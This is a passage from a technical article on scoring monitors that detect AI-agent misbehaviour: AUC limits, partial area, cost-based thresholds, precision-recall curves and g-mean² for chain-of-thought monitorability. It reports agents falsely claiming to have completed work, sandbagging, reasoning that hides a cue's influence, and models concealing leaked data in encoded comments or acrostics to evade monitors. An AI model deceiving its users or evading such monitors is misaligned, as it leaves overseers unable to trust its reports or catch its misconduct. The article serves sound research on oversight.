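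Failures of the third condition are easy to miss because the resulting curve looks normal. Suppose reviewers read all 210 alarms in the running example but only a tenth of the 990 trajectories without an alarm. Those 99 would include about 4 of the 40 missed bad trajectories and 95 benign ones. The labelled cases alone would then give a hit rate of 160 out of 164, or 98%, and a false-alarm rate of 50 out of 145, or 34%. Counting each of the 99 ten times brings the rates back to 80% and 5%, though the hit rate then depends heavily on the four misses.

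### Equal areas, unequal usefulness

Even when a test meets all five conditions, monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold someone will use. For example, three monitors could have scores that follow bell curves and the running example's AUC of 0.96 (0.961 before rounding), but differ in how widely the positives' scores spread compared with the negatives'.

As before, the scores for negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores for positives have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ. The AUC is Φ(m / √(1 + σ²)), so it stays at 0.961 when m = 1.758 × √(1 + σ²). The hit rate at threshold t is Φ((m − t) / σ).

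| Spread of positives (σ) | H at F = 0.1% | H at F = 1% | H at F = 5% | H at F = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 24% | 74% | 99% |
| 1 | 27% | 56% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 66% | 79% | 87% | 94% |

A company that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign runs would catch more than three times as many bad runs with the last monitor as with the first. But if it wanted an initial filter that passes a fifth of benign runs on to a stronger judge, the first monitor would be the best of the three.

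Real ROC curves often cross in this way. Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that people mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, so one is seldom better at every threshold. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

It is possible to work out what an AUC guarantees without assuming bell curves. The curve never falls from left to right, so it is no higher than H to the left of a given F, and no higher than 1 to the right of it. The area is therefore at most F × H + (1 − F), which rearranges to

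H ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / F.

An AUC of 0.96 guarantees a hit rate of at least 60% at F = 10% and at least 20% at F = 5%, but it guarantees no hits at F = 4% or below. A guaranteed hit rate of 50% at F = 1% requires an AUC of 0.995. Most monitors do much better than this worst case, but the AUC alone can't show whether a particular one does.

A small difference in AUC can also come with a large difference in hit rate. In one of Gao's tests, on high-stakes user requests, adding a model's activations to a monitor that used only the text raised the AUC from 0.940 to 0.957. With thresholds set to keep false alarms within 5%, the hit rate rose from 38% to 64%.

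### A probe with an AUC of 0.979

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark that tests whether agents report honestly on their own work. The agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as a corrupted file or an instruction that conflicts with the user's. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

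A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's claims with the record of what had happened and labelled the misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to recognise those claims. The probes use the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the finished transcript, rather than those of the agents themselves. The probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the highest token score becomes the trajectory's score.

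The probe for falsification (explicit false claims) had an AUC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents. The table compares its hit rates with those an equal-spread model predicts from the AUC.

| False-alarm setting, per neutral turn | Positive trajectories caught | Prediction from the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 71% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 79% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 89% |

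The gap at 1% is far too large to be explained by the small number of positives. The mismatch of units probably doesn't explain the gap either. Zhang and colleagues count hits per trajectory but false alarms per neutral turn, which should make the hit rates look better. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a threshold that flags 1% of neutral turns would normally flag more than 1% of benign trajectories. To flag only 1% of them, the probe would probably need a stricter threshold, and it would then catch at most the same 18.9%.

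It is less clear how many benign trajectories the probe flags at each setting. If turns were independent, the 5% setting would flag 56% of benign 16-turn trajectories, which would make a hit rate of 100% much less impressive. At the 1% setting, the AUC puts an upper limit on the share flagged, assuming it compares whole trajectories, as the counts of 37 positives and 295 negatives suggest. The AUC is 0.021 below 1, so on average 2.1% of benign trajectories outscore a positive one. Thirty of the 37 positives fall below the threshold, so every flagged benign trajectory outscores all thirty. The flagged share can therefore be at most 0.021 × 37/30, or 2.6%. At that rate, the equal-spread model would predict a hit rate of about 82%.

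Unequal spreads explain this better. The hit rate climbs from 19% to 100% over a narrow range of thresholds, so the positives' scores must lie close together. A z-ROC line through the first two points has a slope of about 3.9, which means the positives' scores are spread about a quarter as widely as the negatives'. Two bell curves with that ratio would give an AUC of 0.979 and a hit rate of 96% at the 5% setting, very close to the published figures. With mixed units and so few positives, some of this agreement may be luck.

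Taking the highest token score may have contributed to the bunching. The maximum of many values usually varies less than the values themselves, so long trajectories tend to have similar scores. This effect is probably weaker for neutral turns, which contain fewer tokens. If this is the cause, another way of combining token scores might catch more positives at a strict threshold even if it lowered the AUC.

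Zhang and colleagues also combined the falsification probe with probes for concealment and evasive wording, counting an alarm if any of the three crossed its threshold. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 18%, 36% and 74% of positives at the three settings. They conclude that a high AUC doesn't ensure many hits when the limit on false alarms is strict.

### Measuring the part of the curve in use

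The simplest remedy is to report the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate fixed in advance. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the measure is

H at α = the largest H for which F ≤ α.

α should depend on how the monitor will be used, such as how many benign runs reviewers have time to read. The weakness of this measure is that it uses a single point on the curve. At α = 1%, the ten or so highest-scoring negatives out of 1,000 determine the threshold, so a few unusual cases can change the result.

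The partial area uses more of the curve. It is the area under the ROC curve from F = 0 to F = α, and dividing it by α gives the average hit rate over that range:

average H up to α = (area from 0 to α) / α.

For α = 5%, the three monitors with equal AUCs have average hit rates of about 46%, 66% and 82%, so the partial area separates them clearly. Readers should check which version of the partial area a paper reports. For the middle monitor, the raw partial area is 0.033, the average hit rate is 0.66, and the rescaled version that some software prints, in which random flagging scores 0.5, is 0.82.

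Gao describes a case in which training for the partial area improved a monitor at a 10% false-alarm budget but lowered its AUC, so choosing by AUC would have meant picking the worse monitor for that budget. The monitor was a probe that predicts, before a small Llama model answers, whether it will refuse a request. Gao trained one version to maximise the partial area up to F = 10%. This version had a lower AUC than the standard probe (0.918 against 0.934), but at the threshold set for the 10% budget it had a higher hit rate (0.811 against 0.778) and a lower false-alarm rate on the test cases (6.7% against 8.7%).

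Gao calls the result exploratory because the test results had been inspected before this version was tried. A separate version for a 5% budget, whose design Gao fixed in advance, failed, lowering the hit rate from 0.719 to 0.574. The first result shows that AUC and hits at a given budget can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that training for partial area is generally a good idea.

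When the harm from each kind of error is known, even roughly, an evaluator can compare monitors by expected cost. With a base rate of π, and costs C_miss for a miss and C_fa for a false alarm, the expected cost per case is

π × C_miss × (1 − H) + (1 − π) × C_fa × F.

Suppose that 1% of the company's trajectories are bad and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the current threshold, the average harm per trajectory from the running example's monitor's errors is equal to that of 0.15 false alarms. The average is 0.23 at the stricter threshold considered earlier (113 hits and 10 false alarms) and 0.16 at the more lenient one (177 hits and 100 false alarms). If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the lenient threshold has the lowest average of the three, at 0.21 compared with 0.25 for the current one.

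### Does the AUC imply a choice of costs?

Hand argues that the AUC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of how well a classifier sorts cases, because it uses different misclassification costs for different classifiers. Evaluators who don't know these costs often use the AUC because it seems to let them avoid specifying any.

His argument starts from the cost formula. For any ratio between the two costs, some threshold gives the lowest expected cost. If nobody knows the ratio, a reasonable approach is to average the lowest cost over the ratios that seem plausible. Hand showed that the AUC amounts to such an average. If the thresholds are distributed like the monitor's own scores, with positives and negatives pooled, and the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, then

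average lowest cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Thresholds with the same false-alarm rate imply different weightings of misses against false alarms in different monitors. Suppose the three monitors with equal AUCs all have thresholds that give F = 5%, and the base rate is 1%. For the monitor whose positives have half the spread of its negatives, this threshold is the best one if a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is about 36 for the equal-spread monitor and about 98 for the one whose positives have twice the spread. But how much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on what the agents can damage and who reads the alarms, and it shouldn't change because the company tries another monitor. Hand compares using the AUC to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person being measured.

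Hand proposed the H-measure as a replacement for the area under the ROC curve (the H has nothing to do with the hit rate). It applies one distribution of cost ratios to every classifier and measures how much a classifier reduces the expected cost compared with one that can't separate the two classes. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, recommend a default distribution in which errors on the rarer class tend to cost more. They reason that a classifier could otherwise miss every rare case at very little cost.

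In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's derivation but reject its premise that users always choose the best threshold. Many users don't know which threshold is best, and the best one on the validation data may not be best on new cases.

They assume instead that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, regardless of the costs, and that all cost ratios are equally likely. If the two classes carry equal weight, the expected loss is

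(1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4.

This also falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection no longer applies.

The reply does show that the AUC can be coherent, but only for a user who chooses thresholds at random, which few monitoring teams do. Under this formula, even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold loses much of the ranking's benefit. A team with a limit on false alarms may miss its target, perhaps getting 2% when it wanted 1%, but it won't set the threshold so low that the monitor flags half of all benign runs.

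In 2013, Hand and Anagnostopoulos moved toward the opposing view, agreeing that the AUC is coherent when the user flags a fixed share of cases, such as the highest-scoring 2% of transactions that a fraud team has time to investigate. But the AUC then treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they think is rarely if ever appropriate. A team that knows it can investigate 2% should measure performance at 2%.

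The H-measure has its own weaknesses. Flach and colleagues show that it is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative weight of the two kinds of error. They consider Hand's original choice of cost distribution at least as arbitrary as treating all cost ratios as equally likely. Both sides accept that the AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. They disagree about using it as an average of performance in practice. A team that can specify its budget or its costs doesn't need such an average.

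### Precision-recall curves and rare positives

A second dispute concerns what to do when positives are rare, as misconduct by AI agents usually is. A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are true, against the hit rate (recall) as the threshold moves. Precision depends on the base rate:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), an influential case for this curve, argues that ROC plots can mislead because people misread specificity, the share of negatives that are not flagged. If only 1% of trajectories are bad, the running example's monitor has a precision of just 14% at F = 5%. A reader of the ROC plot could miss this, because a specificity of 95% sounds excellent and the point lies close to the left edge. A precision-recall plot for that base rate would show the low precision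 directly.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute a claim that has become common in machine learning, that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better measure than the AUC whenever positives are rare. Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found that authors often made the claim without a citation, or cited papers that hadn't argued for it. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, they compare the two areas by writing both as averages over the positives. For each positive, set the threshold at its score. Then

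AUC = average of (1 − F),

AUPRC = average of precision.

One minus precision equals (1 − π)F divided by the share of all cases flagged. The AUPRC therefore penalises false alarms more heavily at high thresholds, where the monitor flags few cases.

Suppose a monitor ranks 100 trajectories, only two of which are bad, and places those two 2nd and 20th. Its AUC is 0.903. Its precision is 1/2 at the first bad trajectory and 2/20 at the second, which average to an AUPRC of 0.30.

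| Change to the ranking | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 0.30 |
| Bad trajectory moves from 2nd to 1st place | 0.908 | 0.55 |
| Bad trajectory moves from 20th to 19th place | 0.908 | 0.303 |

Each change corrects one wrongly ordered pair, so each adds the same amount to the AUC. The change at the top raises the AUPRC almost a hundred times as much. Which change is worth more depends on how many trajectories the company reviews. If it reads only the top one, only the first change helps it find a bad trajectory. If it reads the top 19, only the second change helps it find one more.

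McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUC and the AUPRC should depend on the intended use rather than on how rare positives are. When false alarms are worse than misses, a measure that emphasises the highest scores is suitable. When misses are worse, the most important mistakes are positives with low scores, and the AUPRC gives these the least weight. When the intended use is unknown, they see no reason to prioritise fixing one mistake over another, which favours the AUC.

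They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with a high base rate. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Selecting for AUC improved both. Experiments on four real datasets gave mixed results when the groups' base rates were similar, but supported the warning more clearly when they were further apart. A company that monitors coding agents and customer-service agents together could have the same problem. If coding agents misbehave more often, tuning the monitor for AUPRC may improve detection mostly among them, so the company should also compute its measures separately for each kind of agent.

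The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that the burden of false alarms is easy to overlook on a ROC plot, but their advice depends on a test set with about the same base rate as real use. In the company's test, one trajectory in six is bad and the precision is 76%, so a precision-recall curve drawn directly from those cases would mislead as much as the ROC curve. McDermott and colleagues object to using the AUPRC as a general-purpose score for choosing models, and that objection doesn't apply to plotting precision at a realistic base rate.

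*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUC, the AUPRC and the precision at a hit rate of 90% for 11 entries in a contest for software that detects early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The evaluation used a ratio of 100 healthy images to each cancerous one. Several entries separated the two kinds of image well, but most had low precision because healthy images were so much more common. At that ratio and hit rate, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a precision of about 15%, and even a precision of 50% requires a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

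To reach the 100-to-1 ratio, Jaspers and colleagues kept all 23,176 healthy test images and repeatedly drew small samples of the cancerous ones. Their confidence intervals therefore leave out chance variation among the healthy images, which determine the false-alarm rate. An evaluator who only needs the precision at another base rate can calculate it from H and F without resampling. Readers can do the same for their own base rate only if the report gives H and F at a stated threshold, because they can't work out these rates from an AUC or AUPRC alone.

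## Scoring chain-of-thought monitors when single cases cannot be labelled

The hit rate, d' and the AUC all depend on knowing which cases are positive, but in one kind of chain-of-thought monitoring, nobody can know this about a single case. Suppose a tester adds a sentence to a medical question saying that most of the user's colleagues believe the answer is A, and the model answers A. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and must decide whether the added sentence, called the cue, changed the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used cues like this one.

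The correct label for a case depends on what the model would have answered without the cue. If it would have chosen A anyway, the case is a negative. Asking the question again without the cue doesn't establish this, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The written reasoning can't establish it either, because the test is meant to find out whether that reasoning reveals the cue's influence.

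### Comparing runs with and without the cue

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, works around this by comparing many runs with the cue to many runs without it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the paper's suite of 13 evaluations, divides them into three types. Intervention evaluations plant a cue. Process evaluations are about which steps a model took on a problem with few valid solutions. Outcome-property evaluations are about something a grader can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Only the intervention evaluations need causal labels, which record whether the cue produced the answer.

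Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, restate the method as follows. Let p₁ be the share of cued runs that give the answer the cue points to, and p₀ the share of uncued runs that give it. The total effect of the cue is

total effect = p₁ − p₀.

At most a share p₀ of the cued runs would have given that answer without the cue. The cue must therefore have caused the answer in at least p₁ − p₀ of them. As a share of the cued runs that gave the answer, this is

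R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the tester runs the medical question 200 times with the cue and 200 times without. The model answers A in 140 of the cued runs (70%) and 40 of the uncued runs (20%). The total effect is 0.50 and R is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. The cue caused at least 100 of the 140 answers, although nobody can say which ones.

If the cue caused exactly 100, a perfect monitor would flag only 71% of the 140. The method allows for this by dividing the share flagged by R, with a maximum of 1:

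minimal hit rate = min(1, share of cued answers flagged / R).

A monitor that flags 70 of the 140 gets 0.50/0.71, or 0.70.

The method also uses two true negative rates (TNR), the shares of negatives left unflagged. In the cued runs, the negatives are the 60 that gave some other answer. If the monitor flags 12 of these, perhaps because the model discussed the colleagues' opinion before rejecting it, the rate is 0.80. In the uncued runs, all 200 are negatives, including the 40 that answered A, because there was no cue to influence them. If the monitor flags 10, the rate is 0.95. The final score, g-mean², is

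g-mean² = minimal hit rate × √(TNR with cue × TNR without cue).

In the example, this is 0.70 × √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.61. The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product, so its square is the product.

### The minimal hit rate is a best case

What a tester would like to know is the monitor's causal recall, the share it flags of the answers that the cue caused. Fu and colleagues prove that the minimal hit rate is an upper bound on causal recall, and they derive a lower bound from the same data:

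(share flagged + R − 1) / R, or zero if this is negative.

In the example, suppose the cue caused 100 of the 140 answers and the other 40 would have occurred anyway. If all 70 flags fell on the caused answers, causal recall would be 0.70, the upper bound. If 40 of the flags fell on the answers that would have occurred anyway, only 30 would fall on the caused ones, and causal recall would be 0.30, the lower bound. The cue may have caused more than 100 of the answers if it also turned the model away from A in some other runs, but causal recall would still lie between these bounds.

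More runs would not narrow this range, because it does not come from sampling error. As long as neither bound reaches 0 or 1, the width of the range is p₀ / (p₁ − p₀), which in the example is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If the model had chosen A in only 5% of uncued runs, the width would be less than 0.08, and if it had never chosen A in those runs, the bounds would coincide. A tester can therefore narrow the range considerably by pointing the cue at an answer that the model rarely gives without it.

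The bounds also move apart when the cue becomes weaker. Suppose a new version of the model answers A in 50% of cued runs instead of 70%, and the monitor still flags half of those answers. R falls to 0.60, so the minimal hit rate rises from 0.70 to 0.83 while the lower bound falls from 0.30 to 0.17. g-mean² would rise because the model has become harder to sway, and this could be mistaken for better monitoring.

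Something similar probably happened in one of Fu and colleagues' experiments. They used three methods to train three small open models to mention in their reasoning how a cue affected them, and scored the results with three monitors. For one trained model on one set of logic puzzles, a score based on the upper bound rose by 12 points out of 100, while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.

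Averaged over all 12 tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. Both scores could rise without causal recall improving, since the true value could have been near the top of its range before training and near the bottom afterwards. But in 14 of the 27 combinations, the lower score after training was higher than the upper score before it, so causal recall must have improved, leaving sampling error aside. In some of these 14, the gap between those two scores is less than a point. The clearest case is Mistral Small 3.2 with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, where the upper score was 46 before reinforcement learning and the lower score was 62 after it.

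Fu and colleagues note that researchers at OpenAI published equivalent bounds in October 2026, in a note called *Beyond g-mean²*.

### Weak effects and small samples

The minimal hit rate makes sense only if the cue has a real effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI's researchers originally checked for one. They ran each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without, and dropped questions where the cue seemed to have no positive effect. But a cue that does nothing will still appear to have a positive effect nearly half the time by chance. Those questions stay in the test, and the monitor gets a low score for failing to find an influence that wasn't there.

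This had produced a misleading result on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Late in a large training run, g-mean² seemed to drop, as though the model had learned to hide its reasons. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of its late wrong answers were not the ones the cue suggested.

Keeping only questions with a large observed effect doesn't solve the problem if the same runs are used for scoring. Questions that pass by luck have inflated effects, which inflate R and lower the minimal hit rate. Guan and colleagues now split the runs at random, using 60% to check whether each question's effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero and the other 40% to compute the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, they report no score. This rule removes the late part of the sandbagging results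 from the graph.

The check is hard to pass because each condition has only 18 runs (60% of 30). If 4 of the 18 uncued runs give the cued answer, at least 10 of the 18 cued runs must do so for the question to count. The published scores therefore apply to cues with strong effects, and a monitor may do worse on weaker influences.

The 12 cued runs left for scoring can also include very few negatives, in which case g-mean² can hide an improvement in the hit rate. Suppose 9 of the 12 cued runs and 2 of the 12 uncued runs give the cued answer, so R is 0.78. A monitor that flags 4 of the 9 and makes no false alarms scores 0.57. A second monitor flags 5 of the 9, which raises the minimal hit rate from 0.57 to 0.71. If it also flags one of the three cued negatives, it scores 0.58, almost the same as the first monitor. Averaging over many questions reduces some of this noise, but readers can't tell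 that one rate rose while another fell unless the report gives the minimal hit rate and both true negative rates separately.

### Variants of the score

Papers that cite the same method often report different quantities. The table applies several of them to the example.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of cued answers flagged | 0.50 |
| Minimal hit rate | 0.70 |
| g-mean² | 0.61 |
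| g-mean, its square root | 0.78 |
| Minimal hit rate × TNR with cue | 0.56 |
| Lower bound × TNR with cue | 0.24 |

The last two are Fu and colleagues' upper and lower scores, which leave out the true negative rate without the cue because it hardly varied between the models they compared. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports an unsquared g-mean for outcome-property evaluations and only the hit rate for process evaluations.

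*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses only the minimal hit rate, following the MonitorBench benchmark. A monitor that flagged every run would score a perfect 1 on this measure, so the measure needs a false-alarm rate alongside it.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, mainly report the share of changed answers that the monitor flags. They first select tasks on which the model's answer is stable without the cue, so p₀ is close to zero and the cue caused nearly all of the changed answers. The simple share is therefore a good approximation to the causal recall.

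### How g-mean² differs from d'

Both g-mean² and d' combine a hit rate with a false-alarm rate, and in ordinary tests with labelled cases, neither depends on how common positives are. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on OpenAI's method, gives this as the reason to prefer g-means to F1, which changes with how often the model misbehaves.

Unlike d', g-mean² does not assume that the scores follow bell curves, and it needs no correction when a rate is 0 or 1. But like balanced accuracy, it changes with the threshold. For the earlier monitor of agent trajectories, the product of the hit rate and the true negative rate falls from 0.76 to 0.56 at the stricter threshold, although d' stays the same. A fall in g-mean² could therefore mean that the reasoning contains less evidence or that the threshold is stricter.

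Random flagging always has a d' of zero, but its g-mean² depends on R. Suppose 90% of cued runs and 60% of uncued runs give the cued answer, so R is one third. A monitor that flags a third of all runs at random gets a minimal hit rate of 1 and two true negative rates of 0.67, for a g-mean² of 0.67. That is higher than the 0.61 of the monitor in the medical example, where random flagging can score at most 0.35. The lower bound does reveal that the monitor is guessing, since its value here is zero.

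Using d' would not remove the labelling problem. If causal recall could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 and the false-alarm rate on uncued runs is 0.05, d' could be between 1.1 and 2.2.

Neither measure takes account of how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the two can rank monitors differently. With ordinary labels, a monitor with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a slightly higher product than one with rates of 80% and 1% (0.798 against 0.792), but the second has a higher d' (3.2 against 2.6).

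### What the scores show about recent models

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement learning runs, further training did not seem to make the models much harder to monitor.

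The results are worse for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra had a lower g-mean² than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for monitors given only the reasoning and for monitors given everything. Its g-mean² was higher for monitors given only actions and answers.

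Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, several gaps mostly closed. The exceptions were the tests of destructive actions and of health questions that include a patient's opinion. In those two tests, the cue shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for each answer. Someone labelling those transcripts one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong.

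Short reasoning is not necessarily hard to monitor, since a model can acknowledge a cue, such as a colleague's opinion, in one sentence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models to reason more briefly and found that the models mostly still acknowledged the cues that influenced them, except under very heavy compression.

Some of the differences between Astra's and Sol's scores come from the monitor or the test. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Astra scored lower than Sol even when both wrote equally short reasoning. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's decision boundary, and partly to Astra's tendency to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation. In a test where the agent secretly leaks confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it concealed the leak more clumsily, not because it was more open. Its actions were easier to catch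 because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

Astra can also control its reasoning much better than earlier models. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as without using certain words, it complied in 61% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16% for Sol. When told to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

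Outsiders have speculated that Astra has a looped architecture, which passes the text through the same layers several times and so might reduce how much reasoning the model needs to write down. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain the increase in control. Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes small open models harder to monitor. When they told a 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal the cue, increasing the number of loops from four to eight cut the minimal hit rate on logic puzzles from 78% to 42%. Most of the other tasks showed no such decline, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

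Scores also depend on how the cue reaches the model. Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared a casual remark with an explicit instruction to act on the same detail and hide having done so. Across seven models, all older than Astra, monitors caught 60% to 94% of the changed answers after the explicit instruction. In two of the four kinds of task, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower after the casual remark. The g-mean² for casual remarks was 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 in the four kinds of task, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across OpenAI's suite. In one kind of task, a system prompt telling the model to concentrate on practical factors cut detection from 16% to 5%, although the remark still swayed the answers.

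Lower monitorability also complicates comparisons of how often models misbehave. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but part of the difference could come from the monitor missing a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. If nearly all the flags were correct, misses could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's hit rate on Astra was less than half its hit rate on Sol.

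## Setting the alarm threshold

Before a monitor goes into use, someone has to choose one point on its ROC curve. The usual rules are to minimise the expected loss from errors, to minimise a weighted average of error rates, or to set a limit on false alarms and catch as much as possible within it. Under any of these rules, the threshold should come from a calibration set of labelled cases used only for this purpose, not to train or test the monitor.

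### Minimising expected cost

Take all the cases whose scores fall in a narrow band around x. Let π be the base rate, f₁(x) the height of the positives' curve at x, and f₀(x) the height of the negatives' curve. Flagging the whole band avoids a miss for every positive in it and causes a false alarm for every negative, so it is worthwhile if

π × f₁(x) × C_miss > (1 − π) × f₀(x) × C_fa.

Dividing both sides by π × f₀(x) × C_miss leaves the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) on the left. The best threshold is where the two sides are equal, so its likelihood ratio is

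β = (negatives / positives) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose that 1 trajectory in 1,000 is bad and that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Then β = 999 × 1/100, or about 10. The monitor in the running example has a d' of 2.49. Since ln(β) = c × d', the best criterion c is 2.30/2.49 = 0.92. This puts the threshold 2.17 standard deviations above the average benign score, where the false-alarm rate is 1.5% and the hit rate is 62%.

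| Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.7% | 89% |

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm matters a lot, but a rough estimate is enough. If a miss is 100 times as bad, any false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 3% gives an expected loss less than 10% above that of the best threshold. If a miss is actually 1,000 times as bad, keeping the rate at 1.5% gives almost twice the expected loss of the best threshold.

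The "cost of a miss" is how much worse it is to miss a case than to catch it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to drive or cycle to work. Driving on a wet day and cycling on a dry one have benefits, while the two mistakes have costs. If an alarm comes too late to prevent most of the damage, catching the case brings little benefit, so the threshold for raising an alarm should be stricter than the full harm of the incident suggests.

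Maximising accuracy is the special case in which both errors are equally bad. In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) give the best criterion for this goal as the natural logarithm of the prior odds of benign to bad, divided by d'. With 999 benign trajectories for every bad one, that criterion is 2.78, and the monitor would catch only 6% of the bad ones. Maniscalco and colleagues warn that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal.

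A weak monitor should hardly ever raise an alarm when positives are rare. With a d' of 1 and the same β of 10, the best threshold catches about 4% of bad trajectories, and the expected loss is only 1% lower than with no monitor.

The values of F and H above assume two bell curves with equal spread. With real scores, the evaluator can skip β and use the calibration set to compute the expected loss at every threshold. This calculation weights the two error rates by the base rate expected in deployment rather than the share of positives in the calibration set.

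### Weighting error rates across datasets

Developers often don't know the base rate or how harmful each kind of error is, and they may have several kinds of harmless input to consider. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on their validation datasets. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

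The validation data contain only ordinary short requests and short attacks, so the threshold depends on just two of the weights. It minimises

50 × F + 5 × (1 − H),

which puts it at a likelihood ratio of 50/5, or 10. This is the same β as in the cost example above.

The weights apply to error rates, and 1% of all benign requests is far more requests than 1% of all attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate (β = 10) implies that one miss is about 100 times as bad as one false alarm. If 1 in 100,000 is an attack, it implies that a miss is about 10,000 times as bad. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by the rarity of attacks and by their wish to almost never flag ordinary requests, while accepting occasional alarms on benign requests that resemble attacks.

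The weight of 2 affects only the test error used to compare probes. This weight combines how common look-alikes are with how much a false alarm on one matters. The ratio of 50 to 2 would be right if false alarms were equally bad for all benign requests and about 1 benign request in 26 was a look-alike. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers would need a much higher weight for look-alikes.

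In an earlier version, misses had a weight of 1, which implies a β of 50. That would give the running example's monitor a false-alarm rate of 0.24% and a hit rate of 37%. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. Revising weights this way is a reasonable way to find out which errors one can tolerate, but the final weights then partly reflect the results the developers wanted and are weaker evidence of how bad each kind of error is.

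They also tried a measure with hard limits on false-alarm rates, but found it confusing because it changed abruptly at the limit.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget

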